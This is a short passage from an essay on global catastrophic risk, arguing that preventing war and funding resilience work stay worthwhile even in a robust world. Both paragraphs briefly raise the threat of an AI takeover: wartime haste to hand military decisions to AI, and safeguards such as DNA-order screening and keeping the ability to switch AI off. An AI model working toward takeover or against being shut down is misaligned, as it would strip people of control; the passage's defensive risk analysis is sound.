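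Preventing war would remain worthwhile even if the world were quite robust. Governments that are fighting, or expect to fight soon, have strong reasons to hand military decisions to AI quickly and to skip safety tests, so a war that humanity would survive could still make AI takeover more likely. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would also be worth preventing for its own sake, even if the survivors recovered completely.

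Cutting resilience work because the world is robust could make the world less robust, since some of that robustness comes from people who maintain stockpiles, monitor diseases and repair power grids. Some resilience work would also help against an AI takeover. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder an AI as well as a terrorist. And if people can still manage without AI, they can switch it off without losing services they need.
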